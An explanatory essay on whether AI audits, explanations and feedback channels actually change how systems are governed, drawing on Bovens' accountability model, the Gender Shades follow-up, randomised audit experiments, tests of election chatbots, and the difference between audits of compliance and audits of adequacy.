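# Do Audits, Explanations and Feedback Channels Change How AI Systems Are Governed?

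## What are audits, explanations and feedback channels meant to do?

Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort CVs, and social media companies use them to decide which posts to remove. When such a system makes a mistake, the person harmed by it usually cannot see how the system works and has no say in how it runs. AI governance refers to the laws, company policies and institutions that people use to try to control these systems and the organisations behind them. Audits, explanations and feedback channels are among its most commonly proposed tools. Each moves information from people who have it to people who lack it, in the hope that mistakes will then be corrected. Whether they are corrected is a separate question, and it is harder to study because people use all three terms loosely.

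### Audits

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation being examined is called the auditee. For example, if an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, an auditor might compare how often it recommends men and women, check the result against a threshold set in advance, and report whether the software meets it.

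Much AI testing falls short of an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They distinguish verification, which confirms a particular claim (such as how much computing power was used in training), from evaluation, which is any measurement or description of a system. An audit may use both to provide assurance, meaning a degree of confidence for the reader that the company's claims are accurate or that it meets the standard. That degree depends largely on how far the auditor had to take the company's word. At the top of their four-level scale, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception, which they think nobody can yet do. Even that audit would show conformity, meaning that the system does what the requirement demands, without showing whether the requirement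 is any good.

It also matters who does the checking. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff do it. In a commissioned audit, the auditee pays another firm to do it. Outside auditors, who include journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators, have no contract with the auditee and do not need its consent.

The literature has no settled names for these arrangements, so the same auditors can get different labels. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to hire auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes these auditors as external, while *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes them as internal because it treats any auditor with a contractual tie as internal. They would be second-party auditors under the definitions in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, because they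 are contractors. They would be third-party auditors under the convention described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), so a company that advertises a "third-party audit" may have paid for it. Under that same convention, journalists and academics who probe a system uninvited do not count as auditors at all.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* illustrates the trade-offs between internal, commissioned and independent audits. Amazon's own reviewers found that an experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company dropped it. Internal auditors are well placed to find such problems, but companies rarely publish their findings. The hiring-software firm HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy, then put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting it. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that predicts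 reoffending without asking permission, and showed that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Independent auditors can publish what they like, but they struggle to get data, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them.

### Explanations

An explanation is an account given to a person of why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. A common example is a bank's letter refusing a loan and listing high existing debt and a short credit history as the main reasons.

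That letter explains one decision. The bank could also describe its whole scoring system, including what data it uses, how it sorts people into categories and what the score affects. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi drew this distinction in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), and added that the kind of explanation available depends on timing. Before a decision, the bank can describe only the system, because there is no decision yet to explain. The exception is a simple, fully disclosed formula, which lets applicants work out their own result. Afterwards, the bank can also tell the applicant which of her data counted and how heavily. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law now covers both kinds of explanation, through data protection rules on a system's general logic and a provision of the AI Act on the "main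 elements" of certain decisions.

A general explanation of how an AI system works may show someone that it is crude, but not whether it treated her wrongly. If she has only the reasons for her own refusal, she can dispute them but can't tell whether many other people were refused for the same reasons.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) says that an explanation of a decision should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out the same. A person might want the answers just to understand the decision, but *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) lists two further aims: contesting the decision, and acting differently to get a better one next time. Both are forms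 of recourse, meaning a change a person can make, or a procedure they can use, to get a different decision.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society does not demand an explanation unless somebody can act on it. A casino, for example, has no reason to ask a winning roulette player why she bet on red. This seems too strict as a description of what people want, since many would like to know why they lost a job even if nobody can do anything about it, but it is about right as a test for a governance tool.

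### Feedback channels

A feedback channel lets users, affected people or outsiders send information or demands to those who run a system. These channels take very different forms, from the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer to a court-like appeals process.

A rating is a quick judgement of a single output. The company pools thousands of ratings and does not have to reply to the people who gave them. A complaint describes a problem and asks somebody to deal with it, whether or not the problem involves a decision about the person complaining. An appeal asks for a review of one decision and, if that decision was wrong, its reversal. In a consultation, the organisation asks for views on questions it has chosen, usually before it has made a decision. On the same social media platform, one user might appeal the removal of her post and another might complain about scam adverts, while the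 company consults both on its draft policy on satire.

Official guidance expects organisations to act on feedback as well as collect it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises them to "capture, act upon and share" feedback. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), part of its policy on responsible AI use, says anyone in charge of an AI system should be able to promise that if someone flags a problem, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system." A rating button alone guarantees neither. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), commenting on a draft of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, argued that affected communities need more than a "consultative" role.

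### What there is to change

The governed state is whatever a governance tool is meant to be able to change, and it has four levels. A decision is what happens in one case, such as a single loan or post. The model is the system that produces the decisions, including its training data, settings and thresholds. Deployment covers whether an organisation uses the model and, if so, where, on whom and for what purpose. A rule is a requirement for the model or its operator, such as a statute, a technical standard or a company's own policy.

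*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. Some objected to an output, some to the system's design, some to any use of AI in that setting, and some to the institution's practices. A few objected to the data centres. Disputes often started with one bad decision and then widened.

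Change can also happen at one level without happening at another. An organisation can reverse every appealed decision without changing the model. Pi and colleagues found institutions deliberately making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting wider change. Or a company can improve a model that it should never have deployed. Knowing that an audit led to changes is therefore of little use without knowing at which level they occurred.

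### Accountability

The most widely used explanation of why anyone who runs an AI system should take notice of an audit or a complaint comes from research on public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a minister (the actor) answering to parliament (the forum).

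Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". An ombudsman often has no power to punish anybody but still gets people redress, and bad publicity can end a career without a fine. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in every case. Publishing information does not by itself meet the definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consultation doesn't either, because it gathers views before a policy is decided and lacks the judgement and consequences that come afterwards. A company that releases two hundred pages about its new model has been transparent, but it is not accountable in this sense unless someone can question it about those pages and its answers can lead to consequences.

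Bovens wrote about public bodies, which often have a formal duty to answer to someone. Private AI companies may have no such duty to the people their systems affect. Those people then have to set themselves up as a forum and hope the company replies, which Pi and colleagues call "accountability-seeking".

### From a finding to a verified change

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, turns this model into a sequence for AI: a request for an explanation, a response, a debate, a judgement, a sanction, and finally an update to the system. Each step has some probability of leading to the next. Kun remarks that discussions of accountability usually leave out the update, though it is the point of the exercise. One more step belongs after it, because an update may not work. Put in terms that fit audits, explanations and feedback alike, the chain runs as follows:

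1. Somebody finds something.
2. The finding reaches a person with authority over the system.
3. That person must respond.
4. The system changes.
5. Somebody checks the change.

As an illustration, if each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the previous one had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). This may be why a tool can look sound at every step and still seldom produce a verified change.

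In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a fraud-detection model from a software company. Each month the model scores 100,000 claims and flags 2,000, and the agency suspends payment on those until an investigator has reviewed them. The model treats income that varies sharply from month to month as a sign of hidden earnings, but part-time workers on irregular shifts also have such income. Investigators eventually clear 1,200 of the 2,000 claims. Part-time workers made 900 of those 1,200, although they are a fifth of all claimants.

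Somebody has to notice this pattern, and the people closest to it are badly placed to do so. Each worker sees one suspended payment. Her letter gives "irregular income" as the reason, which accurately explains her decision but doesn't help her discover the other 899. The agency counts cleared claims every month but doesn't break them down by working hours. An auditor could also miss the pattern if the audit criteria cover only sex and ethnicity.

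Now suppose some of the workers appeal, and a caseworker who has restored forty payments works out what they have in common. The appeals office has no way to report this to the fraud unit, which controls the model, so what she knows stays in her case files. A commissioned audit could fail in the same way if a good report went to the software company under a non-disclosure agreement and never reached the agency.

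Suppose instead that the head of the fraud unit gets the report. He has the authority to suspend the model, but he can also do nothing. Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies may ignore the results, and they treat duties to act after an audit as something to design in from the start. A binding finding, which he would be obliged by law or contract to carry out, would make it harder for him to ignore the report. Without one, he may reply that the software company built the model, and the company may reply that the agency makes the decisions. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands".

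Even if he apologises, pays the 900 workers what they are owed and promises a review, he has changed 900 decisions but not the model, which will flag the same sort of people next month. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs pressure long after they appear to have won.

Finally, the software company retrains the model, and the number of part-time workers wrongly flagged falls from 900 a month to 300. The retraining may have caused the drop, but shifts may also have been steadier that month, or the fraud unit may have been short of investigators and flagged fewer claims of every kind. The retrained model might be wrongly flagging more self-employed people instead. To find out, someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same claims and compare the wrongful flags group by group.

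Some influence takes effect before the chain is complete. Bovens notes that actors often anticipate a bad judgement and adjust before it comes, and Kun allows for a system changing straight after the first request for an explanation. A software company that hears an auditor is coming might quietly fix the income variable that week. Such changes leave very little trace, so something may have changed even when the chain appears to stop early.

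### Seeing and altering

In the benefits case, hardly anyone who could see the problem could fix it. An auditor with full access could read the code and logs but not change them. The caseworker could overturn a decision but never saw the model. The company's engineers could rewrite the model but never saw the appeals. A minister could end the deployment or change the law, but would probably decide based on a one-page summary.

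Much of the argument over AI audits concerns only the power to observe a system, which is different from the power to change it. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least to be able to send a system inputs of their choice and record the outputs, though this cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more access, including to the inside of the model, the training process and interviews with staff. Better access should produce better findings, but it doesn't give auditors any authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues also write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information.

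Public audit offices have long been able to expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually can't enforce anything. Their influence comes from reporting to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister, who can put pressure on the agency. Bovens calls this "diagonal" accountability. An AI auditor with no enforcement powers similarly has to rely on a regulator, a court or the auditee's customers to act on its findings. Power without enough information also does damage. A minister who hears only that the fraud model is "unfair" may scrap the part of it that was catching real fraud, or order the company to fix the wrong variable.

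## How can anyone tell whether they changed anything?

The benefits agency with the faulty fraud model might announce at the end of a year that it commissioned two audits, accepted 34 of their 40 recommendations and decided 5,000 appeals. These figures count activity, and the agency could reach them while its model kept wrongly flagging part-time workers at the same rate as before. The share of recommendations accepted is an especially poor measure, because an auditor can raise it by recommending what the agency already planned to do. Counting how often AI companies reply to outside evaluations of their models has a similar weakness, since a company can reply without changing anything.

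The effect of an audit is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Researchers call the second of these the counterfactual. They cannot observe it, so they estimate it, usually from a comparison group. Suppose that wrongful flags fall from 900 a month to 300 at the audited agency, and from 900 to 500 at similar agencies that had no audit. The best estimate is then that the audit reduced wrongful flags by 200 a month, not 600. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It uses four numbers (both groups, before and after) and assumes that without the audit the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

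Tracing a change to a particular cause is difficult because pressures on a company tend to arrive together. HireVue, the hiring-software firm, stopped using facial analysis after an audit it had commissioned. But Birhane and colleagues point out that it announced its changes only after a campaign group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, so the audit may not have been the only cause. Outsiders can usually establish, at most, an attributable response, meaning a change that public evidence ties to a particular finding. Even that evidence can mislead, because a company may credit an audit for something it was going to do anyway.

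An auditor can check a claimed fix by retesting the system, but reusing the original cases may show only that the company fixed those cases. For example, if the auditor's sample contained forty part-time workers, the software company could make exceptions for those forty. A useful retest therefore needs new cases of the same kind, and preferably some from groups that the first test left out.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

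The best-known attempt to measure an AI audit's effect began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that labelled photographed faces as male or female. The products were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The test set was 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist decided the skin types. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's made no errors on lighter-skinned men but got 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong.

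The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the products again (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested products from two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller face-recognition firm Kairos.

| Company | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
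|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | no data | 8.7% | no data | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no data | 6.6% | no data | 22.5% |

These are error rates. About 270 of the photographs showed darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's errors in that group fell from roughly 56 to 4.

There is decent evidence that the audit contributed to these improvements. IBM released a new version about two months after it received the results, and the other two companies followed within about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Error rates also fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the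 products made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men to begin with. Any general improvement would have produced much the same pattern.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker still. Nobody had measured their products in 2017, so one of the four numbers that difference-in-differences needs is missing. Amazon's 31.4% might have been the same a year earlier, or it might have been 50%, which would mean that a company the audit never named was also improving quickly. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can conclude nothing about how fast the unnamed companies improved. They chose Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos was not free of the audit's influence.

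The comparison shows that products about as bad as those of 2017 were still on sale in August 2018, so the problem had not simply disappeared across the industry as the technology improved. Together with the companies' own statements, this makes it likely that the audit caused, or at least hastened, a good part of the improvement, though the evidence doesn't show how large a part.

It is also unclear how far the improvement extended beyond the test. The researchers had not released their photographs, but *Gender Shades* contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites, and IBM tested its product on its own version of the set. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that companies may have tuned their products to these faces. The follow-up's error rates also leave out photographs in which a product found no face, so a product could have improved its score by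 failing to detect difficult faces. Leaving out results can change an error rate considerably. In its own test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, against 17% in the follow-up, because it counted only the answers in which its product had more than 99% confidence.

A fix for one task does not carry over to another, either. NIST later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Raji and colleagues note that NIST had tested face recognition regularly for years but began measuring such differences only after Gender Shades. If the audit prompted NIST to start, it changed how a public body tests a whole industry, which could well matter more than three product updates.

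In June 2020, during the protests against racism in US policing, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut its product down. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also retire the feature that guessed a person's gender. The companies had first improved their models and then restricted or ended their deployment, and an error rate measures only the first change. Gender Shades contributed to the pressure, since shareholders, civil rights groups and a US senator cited it in letters about police use. But the NIST study, several city bans and the protests also preceded the 2020 decisions, and no one can separate its effect from theirs.

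### Which audits have had consequences

Gender Shades is unusual in having a follow-up. To see what happened after other audits, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They searched the audits and related news stories for documented changes and found that these were fairly uncommon.

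Academic audits usually had no clear effect when they came out, and the researchers often did not ask for one. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic studies that audited a product, model or algorithm contained the word "accountability". Journalists had the most impact. Their work helped bring about a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts, and helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaigners often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, for instance, the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. In the UK, the non-profit law firm Foxglove helped get an exam-grading algorithm reversed and a visa-sorting algorithm halted. The effects of the three consultancies in the review were mostly unclear.

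Auditors whose work led to changes tended to name a target and make a specific demand, and many had support from a court, a regulator or the press. Birhane and colleagues think these features matter more than whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after deployment. This is plausible and fits HireVue's case, where the audit was too general to support any particular demand.

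However, the review cannot show how often audits work. It covered prominent organisations outside academia, whose successes are much easier to find than their failures. Consultancies' reports are mostly confidential, so a consultancy might have fixed dozens of models without any public record. Journalists may also pick targets that are already in trouble. And because Birhane and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition of impact, which included media coverage, some of the effects they list are not changes to a system.

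### Two randomised experiments

Raji and colleagues argue that AI policy should learn from fields with a longer history of auditing. They identify five features on which audit systems differ:

- how targets and scope are chosen;
- how independent the auditors are, including who selects and pays them;
- what access and legal protection they get;
- what professional standards bind them;
- what has to happen after the audit.

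Two experiments from development economics tested some of these features directly. Both assigned audits or auditing rules at random, so the groups were alike on average at the start, and any later difference came from the treatment or from chance. Random assignment deals with the problem that the Gender Shades follow-up could not solve.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would definitely examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Separately, to increase community participation, Olken's team sent hundreds of invitations in some villages to the meetings at which officials accounted for the spending, and in some of those villages it also distributed anonymous comment forms. To measure how much money had gone missing, engineers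 dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's accounts.

Without the promised audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. The certainty of an audit cut this by about eight percentage points. Participation made little difference on average, although more people came to the meetings. It worked better where villagers had a personal stake, as with their own wages, and comment forms helped when schools rather than village officials handed them out. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption had apparently moved to where the auditors weren't looking.

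The second experiment changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private firms to audit their pollution, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

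Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses caused most of the improvement.

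The lesson about who pays seems the most transferable to AI. Companies that commission AI audits usually choose the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat. Even under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and X has changed the firm that audits it. But the Gujarat reforms relied on a second inspector being able to get a comparable reading from the same chimney. A similar check could work for the rate at which hiring software rejects women, but it would work much less well for a judgement that a company has taken "reasonable" steps against a risk, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them, and honest audits might achieve less where nobody has that power.

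The villagers in Olken's study were trying to detect theft from a shared project, which is quite different from appealing a refused loan, so his results do not show that feedback channels are useless for AI. If anything, they suggest that people will pursue their own cases more readily than they will report general patterns, and that the organisation under scrutiny should not control the channel.

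Both experiments also had hundreds of similar villages or plants to randomise, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Regulators could run such experiments on organisations that use AI, since thousands of employers and hospitals buy similar software. They would have to measure quickly, because a software company can replace its model the day after the audit, while a finished road changes little after an engineer inspects it.

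### What would show that the chatbots improved?

A study from autumn 2026, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, raises most of these problems. It tested how seven AI products answered questions about the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

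NPR covered the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) and obtained replies from companies. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because some fixes are made outside the model. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted that Anthropic announced a pop-up in 2024 that would send Claude's users to a voting-information site. A pop-up can help voters without improving the model's answers, and a test that bypasses the website would miss it.

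Comparing the October figure with earlier ones won't settle whether anything improved. In May, researchers found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. October's 13.9% is much lower, but the studies asked different questions and counted different things as failures. And in late October, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides made by six chatbots and found that they failed to give the congressional district for an address 48% of the time.

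Better evidence would come from running the old and new versions of Copilot on the same new questions, through the product voters use. Microsoft should not see the questions beforehand, and the people marking the answers should not know which version produced them. The test should also use enough questions, because a fall in errors from 25% to 15% could easily be due to chance with 50 questions per version, but probably not with 200.

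If Microsoft no longer has the old version, or won't let anyone use it, the testers could repeat their questions on all seven products and see whether Copilot improved more than the products whose makers had changed nothing. They would need this comparison because chatbots were getting better anyway. States United (2026), a US pro-democracy organisation, had already found improvements across nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI, collected in autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Both still sent voters to official state election websites less than half the time.

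The marking would also have to cover refusals. In the October study, voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 25 wrong, and refuses 15. If its maker has it refuse the 25 as well, its error rate drops to zero, but it still answers only 60 correctly. The change may still help voters if the refusals link to the right election office, so a retest should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

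It would be even harder to show that the autumn test caused an improvement. OpenAI announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local officials. Gardner published the October results six days later, so they cannot have prompted the change, though earlier tests might have. ChatGPT may also have started using the new data partway through the October sample, in which case its error rate of one in ten mixes answers from before and after the change. The testers could check this by splitting their sample by date. To show what caused any improvement in Copilot, Microsoft would have to publish which answers it corrected, when, and what alerted it to the problem.

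## When does an audit judge the requirements themselves?

An auditor who retests a system usually applies the same criteria as before, and those criteria may be poor ones. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the US company Cruise. The taxi stopped, but then carried out its programmed response to a collision and pulled over, with the pedestrian still underneath. Several things had gone wrong, including the taxi's failure to track the pedestrian's position (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026, *CEDAR-42001*). But an auditor could have confirmed beforehand that the pull-over manoeuvre existed and worked as described, without asking whether pulling over was the right response.

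Auditors often examine controls, which are measures meant to prevent or catch a problem. An audit can answer four questions about a control and the requirement behind it:

1. Existence: is there a control at all?
2. Operation: does the control work as described?
3. Conformity: does the system meet the requirement?
4. Adequacy: would meeting the requirement secure its purpose?

Only the adequacy question is about the requirement itself. Readers of an audit report can easily mistake a good answer to one question for a good answer to the next. For example, an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, without anyone having tested whether its AI systems are safe. Surve and colleagues simulated an audit against this standard for a self-driving fleet. In the simulation, 89.9% of the entries conformed, but only 34.3% of those earned a "high assurance" rating,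 which also depended on how well the organisation carried out, monitored and improved each practice. They invented the fleet's records, so the figures show that an entry can conform without earning a high assurance rating, but not how often this happens in real companies.

### A screening model that passes its test

Suppose a health regulator lets clinics use a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The purpose is to get people treated before they lose their sight. The regulator requires the model to miss at most 10% of people with the disease in the vendor's test data. Those data include 1,000 such people, and the model misses 70 of them, or 7%.

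The vendor took its photographs with new cameras, but many clinics have old ones that produce blurrier pictures. To test how well the model works in clinics, specialists examine 5,000 consecutive clinic patients, regardless of the model's result for each. They find the disease in 400 people, 72 of whom the model had missed. That miss rate of 18% is too far above 10% for chance to be a likely explanation.

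The software also has a control that rejects blurred photographs and asks the nurse to take another. Auditors could truthfully report any of the following:

| Question | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The software includes a blur check | The control exists |
| Operation | The check rejects 198 of 200 photographs below its sharpness setting | The control works as described |
| Conformity | The model misses 70 of 1,000 cases in the vendor's data (7%) | The model meets the 10% limit |
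| Adequacy | The model misses 72 of 400 cases in the clinics (18%) | Meeting the limit on the vendor's data does not protect clinic patients |

A hospital manager who hears only that the model "passed its audit" can't tell which of these an auditor checked.

Whether the clinic result counts against the model or against the rule depends on how the rule is worded. If the regulator had applied the 10% limit to clinic patients, missing 18% would simply violate it, and nobody would need to question the requirement. But even that rule might be inadequate. Suppose the vendor improves the model until it misses 40 of the 400, exactly 10%. If 100 of the 360 it finds never get an appointment, 140 of the 400 still go untreated.

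An adequacy audit also depends on the answers to the other questions. If nurses had been switching off the blur check, the 18% might have resulted from misuse and would be poor evidence that the rule was wrong.

### Suitable criteria and levels of assurance

Accountants already have to consider whether criteria are fit to audit against. Their general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

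Under this standard, an auditor must decide before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing likely to affect those decisions. Criteria are reliable if different auditors using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable.

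If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, the auditor must turn the job down unless the law requires her to take it. If it does, she may not say in her report that she followed the standard. If she discovers the problem after accepting the job, she must consider withdrawing. If she stays, she must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

An auditor reporting to hospitals on the eye-disease model could well object that the criteria are incomplete because they ignore the kind of photographs hospitals will use. However, the IAASB tells auditors to presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. The clinic results would indicate otherwise, but an auditor who has tested only the vendor's data won't have seen them.

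Suitability is also a weaker test than adequacy. It concerns whether the criteria produce information that readers can use, not whether meeting them prevents blindness. A 10% limit on missed cases, measured on clinic patients, could be suitable even if 10% was far too many.

The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion, such as "the model missed fewer than 10% of cases in the test data". She also has to examine the company's controls over how it produced the figure, not just ask staff about them. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts more risk, and reports that nothing came to her attention to make her believe the figure was wrong.

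Raising the level of assurance does not make an audit assess whether the requirements are adequate. Reasonable assurance about the vendor's test would give hospitals strong grounds to believe the 7% figure, but no information about their own patients. It might even do harm if they took the auditor's greater confidence as a sign that the model was safer.

### Compliance and risk

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts financial auditing to AI through a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks those requirements into conditions specific enough that the available evidence gives a clear answer. The criteria must be public, the auditors must have standardised training, and at least part of the result must be published.

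The auditor can test the system directly or check evidence from the company's own tests. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the company's evidence because this is cheaper and because auditors may be poor judges of their own testing. For the eye-disease model, though, this could mean only checking the vendor's calculations on photographs the vendor supplied.

They acknowledge that a criterion audit depends on the rule behind it. If the rule is too broad, the audit has little force, and if it is too narrow, the audit becomes a routine checklist. They developed their method on New York City's law on hiring software, which sets no passing score and mainly requires a comparison of how the software treats different groups. They added their own criteria, including that somebody at the company must be accountable for bias and have influence over changes to the product. These additions make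 the calculations more trustworthy, but the law still doesn't require the company to reduce any bias the audit finds.

*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), by a team of academics and staff from the drug company AstraZeneca, distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares an organisation's procedures with existing laws and regulations. Risk assurance asks open-ended questions about how each part of the business identifies and manages risk. The team favours risk assurance because a multinational faces different laws in different places and can't easily audit every office against the same ones.

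Risk assurance can reveal that a rule is inadequate. An auditor who asked a clinic how it would know if the model was missing people might learn about the old cameras, even though no rule mentions them. But risk assurance won't necessarily expose such gaps. Mökander and colleagues want managers to have room to justify their own choices, and an auditor who accepts any justification that sounds sensible may achieve less than one who uses a checklist.

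### Who judges a company's safety framework

Most leading frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test and control their most capable models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the company's application of it are good enough for the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to outside compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They also warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. An accurate compliance review could have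 the same effect if the framework requires very little.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of this chapter, and a web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement from them.

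A company that signs up to this chapter must assess its framework at least once every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it is no longer following it, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The assessment has two parts:

- Adequacy: are the framework's measures appropriate for the risks of the company's models, both now and over the next 12 months?
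- Adherence: has the company followed the framework and, if not, when and why did it depart from it?

The company itself makes both assessments. It also sets the criteria for which risks are acceptable, although it must justify them. Its board, or a similar independent body, must receive assurance that its risk management is adequate, but this assurance has to come from outside the company only "as appropriate". The chapter also provides for independent evaluators, but their job is to test models.

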